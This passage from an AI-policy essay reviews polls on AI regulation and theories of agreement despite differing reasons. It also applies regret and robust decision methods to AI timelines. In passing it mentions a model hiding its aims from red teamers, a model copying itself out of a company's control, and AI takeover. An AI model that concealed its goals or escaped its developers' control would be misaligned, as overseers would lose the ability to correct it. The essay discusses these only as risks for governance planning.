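The parties differ much more on regulation in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or "about the right amount". That included 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans, a gap of 22 points, whereas the AI Policy Institute found no gap on mandatory testing. People may find it easier to agree on a test than on how active the government should be.

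Support may also depend on which party is in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become less confident than Republicans that the federal government can regulate AI effectively. This could explain why Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the government had done too little, but less supportive of its national-security tests.

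The two polls also recruited respondents differently. Annenberg used a probability panel, in which researchers select people at random, whereas the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up for online surveys. Weighting can correct for differences in age or past votes, but not for whatever makes someone volunteer for surveys.

The polls disagree about which age group is most worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those 65 and older. In Annenberg's poll, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade, compared with 30 per cent of the oldest group. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose most among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 per cent in a year. The questions and samples differ,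 so it would be unwise to build a political strategy on either pattern.

### What happens when safety has a price?

Support falls when people hear about a measure's possible drawbacks, but not by much. In the Gallup survey, 97 per cent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Asked to choose between keeping rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules, 80 per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed, and the rest were unsure. Eighty-eight per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of both Republicans and independents chose the rules.

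The risk of losing ground to China is a harder test of public support for safety policies, because Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten and 37 per cent gave it a ten. People who want both safety and leadership can say so in separate questions without choosing between them.

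*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats, though more of them supported regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the firm had asked about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority in every party supported them. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, but other things also changed between the two polls.

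In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used a conjoint design, in which participants repeatedly chose between two made-up proposals. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

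Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. Since one proposal in each pair must win, safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because in many random pairs both proposals have the same objective. If a little under half of the pairs were like that, safety won about 60 per cent of the contests in which it faced innovation, which is a clear preference but much smaller than Gallup's 80 to 9.

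The two results differ, but both could be right. Gallup's respondents were all American and weighed existing rules against having fewer. In the experiment, both proposals were forms of regulation, and people had other features to consider. Someone can strongly want rules without caring much about how strict they are.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Other preferences varied even more. Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology companies, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between companies and government, and neither Americans nor Chinese favoured international rules over national ones. The experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is weak evidence of how people in these countries would view an audit of a frontier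 developer.

Left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people chose, but those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, gave more weight to safety. Opponents in the expert debate can support the same measure for different reasons. Among the public, people on the left and right may often have the same reason, which is that AI worries them. Support of that kind crosses party lines but rests on one shared reason, so it could weaken if people stopped worrying.

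Support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Many of the voters who chose the ban over no regulation apparently just wanted the government to do something.

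The same poll measured support for federal oversight in eight ways and found a majority each time, from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation. An advocate of oversight could truthfully quote either figure, and someone campaigning for a ban could quote 63 per cent.

### Does the arrival date matter to the public?

Experts disagree about AI timelines, but timelines seem to have little effect on what the public wants. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast.

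Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs to AI, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not change their policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable than a near one. They ran the experiment in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away and AI could do much less than it can now, so a warning of imminent disruption might be more persuasive today.

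This may be good news for policies meant to work on any timeline, since support that doesn't depend on a date should hold if the forecasts change. But people may simply not have connected the date with the policy. Someone who had considered the date carefully might well have wanted retraining sooner if jobs were going to disappear sooner. The experiment was also about unemployment policies, and public opinion on audits or safety testing might respond differently.

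### Approval is not priority

Most of these questions are about policies that people may never have thought about. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and automation alongside widespread pessimism about jobs. Verasight's results suggest that response options can hide much of this lack of knowledge. On disclosure, everyone it counted was either for or against. When the same people could say that they did not know enough, 33 per cent did so about the AI industry's own proposals for regulation, and 56 per cent about whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety.

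Verasight's respondents also varied in how strongly they supported these policies. Fifty-five per cent strongly supported disclosure and 53 per cent independent review, but only 45 per cent letting the government block a release. A politician deciding whether to fight an AI company would learn more from these figures than from the totals of 80 or 89 per cent.

Politicians cannot tell from even strong support how many people would change their vote over AI. To measure how much people prioritise AI, pollsters have to ask them to rank it against inflation, health care or crime, or ask what they would give up for it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without caring much about AI themselves.

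Opinion can move quickly once AI affects people directly. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which could be chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and by the summer 44 per cent were strongly opposed.

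People who support regulation in general may also disagree about who should have the power to enforce it. In the Gallup survey, 54 per cent wanted the government to make rules for AI companies and 53 per cent wanted the companies to agree on a shared set of rules, so some people must have chosen both. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Forty-nine per cent said the government, 16 per cent said the company, and 35 per cent were not sure.

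## Why do different worldviews lead to the same policies?

Judges and lawmakers often have to reach a decision while disagreeing about the principles behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) called the outcome an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without settling their deeper reasons. One person may support a law protecting endangered species because we have obligations to nature, another because those species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine.

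### Agreeing on a decision without a theory

One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past.

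People who lose under an agreement like this "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein put it, because nobody has ruled out their theory. Narayanan can likewise call for audits without conceding anything about superintelligence. But agreement does not make a decision good. Sunstein pointed out that everyone might understand a rule against working before the age of twenty, but it would still be unjust. He also expected reasoning from precedent to work less well in politics than in court, because politicians may have no precedents to start from. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, where there is little past practice to draw on.

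In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that people working on AI policy agree on specific policies even when their reasons differ. They feared that a split between researchers studying AI's existing harms and those studying dangers from more advanced systems would lead policymakers to see the field as a set of interest groups. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting the missiles.

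Stix and Maas set two conditions for setting a disagreement aside. It has to look relatively intractable, because nobody can settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. There also has to be an urgent practical problem that both sides share. They gave four examples of where the two groups could work together:

- Norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse.
- International rules on military AI.
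- Policies against disinformation produced with AI.
- Limits on tools that let governments or companies secretly shape what people think and do.

In the last case, one group worries about surveillance today, while the other worries that a future generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later generations.

The dispute over timelines meets the first condition. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as "paradigmatic". Eight weeks of structured debate in 2023 barely changed the views of either side of the dispute. Urgency is harder to agree on, and Stix and Maas admit that they simply assume it and that others might not. But people who expect slow change can still see a need for safety rules. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's view, new technologies normally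 go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

Stix and Maas also admit that these agreements can be brittle, since people who have not discussed their reasons may not know when they will start to disagree. They consider such an agreement a stopgap. If two groups settle quickly on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another.

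### Would the agreement survive a change of power?

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) described a deeper kind of agreement, in which people with opposing religious and moral doctrines accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls was mostly interested in people who agree on abstract principles but may disagree about particular cases. Sunstein was mostly interested in the reverse, which is much closer to what has happened in AI policy.

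Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side can get its way. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might tolerate each other where neither could win, but both thought a ruler should suppress false doctrine, so toleration would end once either became dominant. Rawls's test for telling the two kinds of agreement apart is whether each side would keep its part if it gained power.

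Advocates of a pause can sign the same statement today as a company that supports voluntary testing only to head off a stricter law. The advocates would probably still want audits if they ran the government, because they would need to know when to lift the pause. The company might drop voluntary testing once the threat of a stricter law had passed.

### The reasons, camp by camp

The table gives each camp's reason for supporting each measure. Each camp's members have stated these reasons, except for those in italics, which follow from its other views.

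| | Rapid takeoff | Normal technology | Market first | Pause | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Other controls will fail against AI far more capable than people | It helps, alongside other controls | Public research can stop models revealing sensitive data | A pause can end only when safety has caught up | **No reason:** *surveillance AI already does what its owner wants* |
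| Shared infrastructure | *Governments need to see self-improvement coming* | Long, messy tasks reveal more than benchmarks | Better measurement should come before rules | *Inspectors need tests and computers to enforce a pause* | *Incident records document harm to ordinary people* |
| Transparency | A company could build a world-changing system in secret | *Regulators can learn from early accidents* | Published security policies help prevent data breaches | *Outsiders could spot a company breaking the pause* | *People can find out how companies use AI on them* |
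| Audits | They may give warning before a company loses control | They help people judge how far to trust AI | **Objects** *to compulsory audits for theoretical harms* | *They help to show when safety has caught up* | *They can detect discrimination;* **no reason** *if they cover only catastrophes* |
| Red teaming | *It may expose a model that hides its aims* | It gives defenders time to prepare | *It finds faults before customers do* | *Failures strengthen the case for a pause* | *It finds leaked personal data and biased answers* |

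Critics who focus on AI's present harms have the least reason to support alignment research. If a government uses facial recognition to track protesters, the system is doing what its owner intends, and making it follow instructions better could make the harm worse.

The market-first objection to audits is mainly about legal duties. Dean Ball, who proposed transparency measures with Kokotajlo in 2024, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that early rules tend to lock in somebody's guesses about the future. SB 1047 would have written a computing-power threshold into California law, and Ball thinks the threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He prefers "no regrets" measures, which are useful however AI develops.

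The table's five columns do not give five separate reasons for each measure. The rapid-takeoff and pause camps both believe that companies may soon build AI they cannot control. If they are wrong about that, much of the argument in both columns fails.

### How much does an extra reason add?

Suppose a law requiring audits could be justified because audits catch faulty products, detect discrimination or warn of dangerous capabilities. Suppose also that the chances of each reason being sufficient on its own are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and that these are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the chance that at least one is sufficient is 0.88. The law is therefore much more likely to be justified than it would be if it rested on the strongest reason alone, which has a 0.6 chance of being sufficient.

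Now suppose all three justifications need developers to tell auditors the truth, and the chance that developers do so is 0.7. If the original figures are conditional on developers being truthful, the chance that at least one justification holds falls from 0.88 to 0.7 × 0.88, or about 0.62.

| Number of sufficient reasons | Independent | With a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.88 | 0.62 |
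| At least two | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Strict overdetermination takes at least two sufficient reasons, and even if the reasons are independent, that is no better than a coin toss here.

With the shared premise, no number of extra arguments can raise the first figure above 0.7. A fourth reason with a chance of 0.5 would raise it only from 0.62 to 0.66, while increasing the chance of truthful disclosure to 0.9 would raise it to 0.79. Supporters of audits might therefore gain more from penalties for lying to auditors, or from protecting whistleblowers, than from finding another argument. (If the original chances already allowed for dishonest developers, the figure would start at about 0.69, but the same ceiling would apply.)

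A coalition is more fragile than the justification for its policy. If three groups each support audits for one of these reasons, and each leaves when its reason fails, the chance that all three stay is only 0.12. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, some philosophers set a similarly demanding standard for coercive laws, requiring that every member of the public have a sufficient reason to endorse them. On the convergence view, those reasons can differ. Two people can likewise trade apples for bananas because each wants the other's fruit, but the trade depends on both of them continuing to want it.

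### When people agree only on a word

Sunstein also described people who agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. American legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and left others to decide what those words meant.

The word "audit" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean checking a company's paperwork to see whether it ran the tests it promised, or getting deep access to the model itself. The paperwork check might satisfy someone who mainly wants companies to keep their promises, but it would do little for Kokotajlo, who wants warning of a danger that the company may have missed or concealed. Deep access would serve him better, but a company worried about its trade secrets might fight it while accepting a paperwork check. All these people would count as supporters in a survey on "third-party audits".

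The term "artificial intelligence" causes the same trouble. Ball notes that some people mean systems that could do all human cognitive work, while others mean very good language models and refuse to take anything more advanced seriously.

Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests with the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They call an agreement that contains only such principles the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and still have no policy. Sunstein (2007) is more forgiving of vague wording, and in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* considered agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions.

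The difference may be that courts can decide what a constitution means and agencies can define "feasible", so someone at least has the job of making the vague wording precise. The 2025 joint essay in Asterisk called for audits without saying who would define or conduct them. One way to find out how much supporters of such a call agree is to describe an audit precisely enough that a company could fail it, and then ask whether they still support it.

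### Does measurement settle the other disputes?

Every camp in the table has some use for better measurement of AI. One explanation is that people support it because they expect the results to settle their other disagreements.

Ball's change of mind is good evidence that this can happen. He opposed SB 1047 partly because models in 2024 were too poor at reflecting on their work, catching mistakes and backtracking to make him worry about near-term catastrophe. He publicly promised to change his position if they improved. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model, and after a few weeks of experimenting he concluded that models had improved. A year later he supported SB 53, California's successor to the bill.

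But Ball had said beforehand what would persuade him, and he trusted his own judgement of whether it had happened. The dispute between the AI Futures Project and the normal-technology camp is much harder to settle this way. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks this will make its opponents' calculations about AI's limits irrelevant. On that view, slow progress before then is little evidence against the forecast. Impressive test results wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they expect adoption to be slow even if AI does well on tests.

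Rawls thought agreement on principles of justice was "worthless" unless people also agreed on rules for assessing evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds a similar gap in AI policy. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio brings it together, but Bommasani knows of no established process for turning it into scientific consensus. The quantity of research does not solve this. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet there was still very little evidence on something as basic as what people use AI models for.

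Bommasani wants NeurIPS to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors try to reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. When they fail, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and may set out competing interpretations. A similar process could at least establish which AI disputes are about facts. It would be harder to run for AI than for the climate if AI systems changed substantially during the discussions.

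Opposing camps probably agree to measurement for the simpler reason that each expects to use the results and that agreeing to measure something commits nobody to act on it. They may be less willing to agree once a result can delay a product or trigger a legal duty. The results also may not change anyone's mind unless people say in advance, as Ball did, which result would change theirs.

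## How can a policy be tested against short and long timelines?

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still ask how a policy would turn out if it arrived on each of the dates they expect. They might check whether the policy beats doing nothing in every plausible future, whether it has the highest expected value, or whether it has the smallest maximum regret. These three tests require numbers, or at least rough rankings. People can also write several futures as stories and trace what the policy would do in each.

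### An invented example

Suppose a government has three options. It can hire specialists and buy computing power so that it is able to test frontier models. It can require developers to obtain a licence on strict terms, starting now. Or it can do nothing. The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each option if transformative AI arrives within a few years (short), in about ten years (medium) or after several decades (long).

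| | Short | Medium | Long | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Strict licensing now | 60 | 10 | −40 | 45 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Licensing does the most good if the timeline is short, because it restrains dangerous systems just in time. If the timeline is long, it holds back useful products for decades under rules written for old technology. Testing capacity does less good than licensing does on a short timeline, but it does no harm on either timeline.

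A policy passes this test if it is **better than inaction in every future**. Testing capacity passes, but licensing fails because it is not better than inaction on the long timeline. The test doesn't require probabilities, so people could apply it together without discussing dates. It is crude, though, because a free leaflet that did a tiny amount of good would pass, while a policy worth 100 on two timelines and −1 on the third would fail.

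**Highest expected value.** Expected value is the average of a policy's results, weighted by how likely each future is. Suppose everyone gives the medium timeline a 30 per cent chance. If *p* is the chance of the short one, the long one gets 0.7 − *p*, and the expected values are:

- Testing capacity: 30*p* + 7.5 + 5(0.7 − *p*) = 25*p* + 11
- Strict licensing: 60*p* + 3 − 40(0.7 − *p*) = 100*p* − 25

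The two are equal when *p* is 0.48, so anyone who gives the short timeline more than 48 per cent prefers licensing.

| Chance of short timeline | Testing capacity | Strict licensing | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | −15 | Capacity, inaction, licensing |
| 35% | 19.75 | 10 | Capacity, licensing, inaction |
| 60% | 26 | 35 | Licensing, capacity, inaction |

All three people prefer testing capacity to nothing, but the person at 60 per cent gives up 9 units by settling for it over their first choice. Even people who all expect AI soon might disagree about which policy is best. Lifland and colleagues' estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent, which includes values on both sides of the threshold in this example.

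**Smallest maximum regret.** Regret compares a policy with the best one available in the same future. In symbols, the regret of policy *j* in future *f* is

R(*j*, *f*) = max P(*k*, *f*) − P(*j*, *f*)

where P is how well a policy performs and *k* runs through every available policy. On the short timeline the best result is licensing's 60, so testing capacity has a regret of 30. It is the best option on the other two timelines, so 30 is also its maximum. Licensing has its largest regret on the long timeline, where it scores −40 and testing capacity would have scored 5. Inaction has the largest maximum regret of all, because on the short timeline it forgoes 60 units.

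A more cautious rule, max-min, picks the policy with the best worst-case result. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to assess climate policy, describes max-min's recommendations as often too conservative. Here max-min would also choose testing capacity, but it would rank inaction above licensing, because licensing's 60 units on the short timeline do not count.

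### Where minimum regret misleads

A policy that minimises maximum regret can be strict. If licensing cost less than 25 units on the long timeline, instead of 40, its maximum regret would fall below 30 and it would beat testing capacity. Something similar can happen in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies across 100 different model structures and looked for the one with the smallest maximum regret. The researchers averaged over the uncertain quantities within each structure and used regret only to compare structures, to which nobody could assign reliable probabilities. Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong favoured faster emissions cuts.

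The result also depends on which options people include. Suppose someone adds an emergency halt to all frontier development, worth 80 on the short timeline, −20 on the medium and −100 on the long. Hardly anyone would choose it by this test, since its maximum regret is 105. But it raises the best available result on the short timeline to 80, which increases the maximum regret of testing capacity to 50 and leaves that of licensing at 45. Licensing now ranks first, although neither policy has changed.

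*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists other faults that the statistician L. J. Savage found in his own rule. A view counts the same however few people hold it, participants can change the outcome by lying about how likely they think each future is, and a remote but terrible possibility can dominate the result. This last fault matters in AI policy, where some people's worst case is human extinction, which others consider fanciful.

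The way people measure regret can also change the ranking. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by the best result available in that future, because losing $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. Licensing's regret of 45 on the long timeline is nine times the best result available there. Inaction's regret always equals the best result, so licensing is worse than inaction by this relative measure.

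### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues set out a method called robust decision making in a book published by the research organisation RAND. They did not want policymakers to apply Savage's rule mechanically. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them, and all three are in dispute over AI.

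The method looks for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. Analysts usually start with a plan someone has already proposed. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
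2. A computer model works out how each plan would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. Analysts look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. The participants decide whether a change that would prevent those failures is worth its cost, or return to the first step with a better plan.

The 48 per cent threshold in the invented example is a small version of this. It is how likely someone would have to think the short timeline is to prefer licensing, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how likely that timeline actually is.

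A water agency in southern California used the method on a 2005 plan that didn't account for climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 cases. In 120 of them it cost at least a fifth more than the agency's best estimate, usually because rainfall declined, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, all at the same time. When RAND kept the same early investments but added a review every five years, with corrections if supply was falling behind demand, the number of costly cases dropped to about 30. The agency chose a version with reviews and some extra water recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25. Some customers who doubted climate change also supported the plan.

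RAND also studied whether federal insurance against terrorism would save taxpayers money. It varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay them nothing, and concluded that the insurance would be costly. At almost any other level of payment, it would save money. The answer therefore depended largely on how Congress would respond to an attack. The same may be true of AI policy. People argue most about when advanced AI will arrive, but a policy's success may depend more on whether officials would act on what a test finds.

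### Applying it to frontier AI

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses robust decision making to criticise AI companies' safety frameworks. These frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific protective step if a model shows a specific capability. But each company wrote its own framework, organised mostly by type of danger, and the frameworks focus on preventing harm. Mengesha describes cases they do not clearly cover, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

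Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans stating how they would respond, what would trigger the response and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Participants would not need to agree on how likely any scenario was. But Mengesha admits that organisations might file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

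The paper uses the reasoning of robust decision making but does not run a model. The proposal *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures and find those in which a think tank's policies fail. General-purpose software for this kind of modeling already exists, but the proposal's author knew of nobody doing it for AI governance.

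Such a model would have a much weaker basis than the one used for water. Engineers know roughly how rain reaches an aquifer, but nobody has a comparable account of how licensing affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. A thousand runs would mostly repeat the modeller's guesses. They could still show which guesses determine the result, but the share of runs that end well would not be the probability of a good outcome. The proposal acknowledges that think tanks using the same model might all make the same mistake.

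RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes a less mathematical approach. Defence planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the report advises officials to treat AI forecasts the same way. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback on the report. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

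Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose in advance what would make them revise their plans. The triggers might include AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or largely automating more than half of AI research. They would serve the same purpose as the water agency's five-year review, though they might come much closer together. Sarma and colleagues warn that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right.

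### Broad timelines and a portfolio

Policymakers still have to decide which timelines to plan for. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should have either short or long timelines. He reasons that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and that many of them are very unsure themselves.

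Kokotajlo previously thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an interval from three years away to a hundred. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier, but even a 65 per cent chance before 2028 leaves a 35 per cent chance that it happens in 2028 or later.

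Ord warns against two bad responses to this uncertainty. A minister might choose whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or a government might wait until the uncertainty is resolved, by which point there will probably be time only for hasty measures.

Ord recommends a portfolio. Governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against AI coming early, when the world is least prepared. People who already work on AI safety may be doing too much of this and neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. He gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book kept about 80 per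 cent of its expected value. For someone who thought the chance was 60 per cent, it would keep only 40 per cent.

A portfolio of policies can be robust even if the individual policies are not. Suppose an emergency response programme is worth 20 on a short timeline and −5 on a long one, while a training programme for researchers is worth −5 on a short timeline and 20 on a long one. Together they are worth 15 on either timeline, but a government that tested each programme separately would reject both because each has a negative value on one timeline.

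Ord also thinks longer timelines should make people less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world. By 2035 the leading AI companies, the main technology and the government in Washington could all be different. That is a reason to prefer a testing body that can change its methods over a law that names a particular kind of model.

### Do short timelines deserve extra weight?

Even people with broad timelines may decide to concentrate on the early dates because they think the danger is greater then and fewer people are working on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this reasoning. The paper uses "leverage" to mean how much difference someone's work can be expected to make if a given timeline turns out to be right. A sensible plan considers both a timeline's leverage and its probability.

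If AI takes longer, they argue, people working on safety have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. But governments and others will also have had time to act, so there may be less risk left for any one person to reduce.

Their less familiar argument is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. The two authors separately estimated the chance of a near-best future, assuming no takeover, for three dates on which AI research might become fully automated:

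| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth about 29 per cent more in 2035 than in 2027 on the first author's figures, and 54 per cent more on the second's. Concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only for people who could reduce the risk by that much more in 2027 than in 2035. The authors think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately could do this. They doubt that funders could, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, they tentatively favour planning for about 2045, when they think society is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

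These numbers are very rough. The first author calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", and the four probabilities behind that author's 0.14 multiply to about 0.16. Both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first. Much of the fall by 2045 comes from their belief that China would have more influence by then and that this would make a good future less likely, so someone who did not share that belief would get a different answer.

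The conclusion drawn from a payoff table can depend heavily on the benefits assumed for each timeline. In the invented example, licensing has its largest benefit on the short timeline, so a person who expects that timeline is more willing to accept the risks of licensing. If testing capacity were worth 50 on the medium timeline instead of 25, perhaps because staff had time to develop much better tests, the threshold for preferring licensing would rise from 48 to 58 per cent. The two camps may therefore need to argue about what a policy would achieve on each timeline, as well as how likely each timeline is.

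### Tracing a policy through written scenarios

Numbers are hard to assign when a policy's effects depend on how a rival government reacts. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses written scenarios instead. He is a visiting fellow at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and wrote the piece for the AI Futures Project, most of whose staff tentatively agreed with it. He asks how a policy would affect four possible ways of developing AGI:

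| Plan | Who is in charge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | They slow development and check that neither is secretly training more powerful models |
| B | The US government | It builds a lead of at least a year, then uses the time for alignment research |
| C | Companies that worry somewhat about alignment | They gather computing power to get ahead, so that they can slow down later |
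| D | Companies racing each other | The leader is not concerned, and a few employees work on the risks |

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the best plan and the least likely. A good policy should make Plan A or B more likely, or make any of the plans go better, without doing much damage under the others. He found few specific policies he was comfortable with.

One is a joint select committee of Congress, which might spend two years investigating how the country should prepare for rapid AI progress. It would have expert staff and could compel company leaders to testify. Marsh thinks Congress needs to understand the problem whichever plan is chosen. People with different values would also share the committee's power, which matters to him because he fears that a few people could use AI to take control.

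The other is a chip policy with two parts. The government would keep a register of where the most powerful AI chips are and who owns them. It would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each could check on the other without switching off the data centres that companies and their customers depend on. Neither part would limit American companies until there was a deal.

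He is unsure whether five other policies would do more good than harm:

| Policy | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres secure against foreign states | Thieves could not steal the models | Outsiders would see less, so a company could more easily automate AI research in secret |
| Preparing to sabotage rival data centres | A larger American lead might bring China to a deal | China might protect its data centres better, or attack first |
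| Export controls on AI chips | China would have less computing power | Smuggling would increase, and China would build its own supply |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | China would take longer to make its own chips | China's equipment industry might grow faster in the long run |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AI | American companies would stop racing each other | It would concentrate power, and the government might run it badly |

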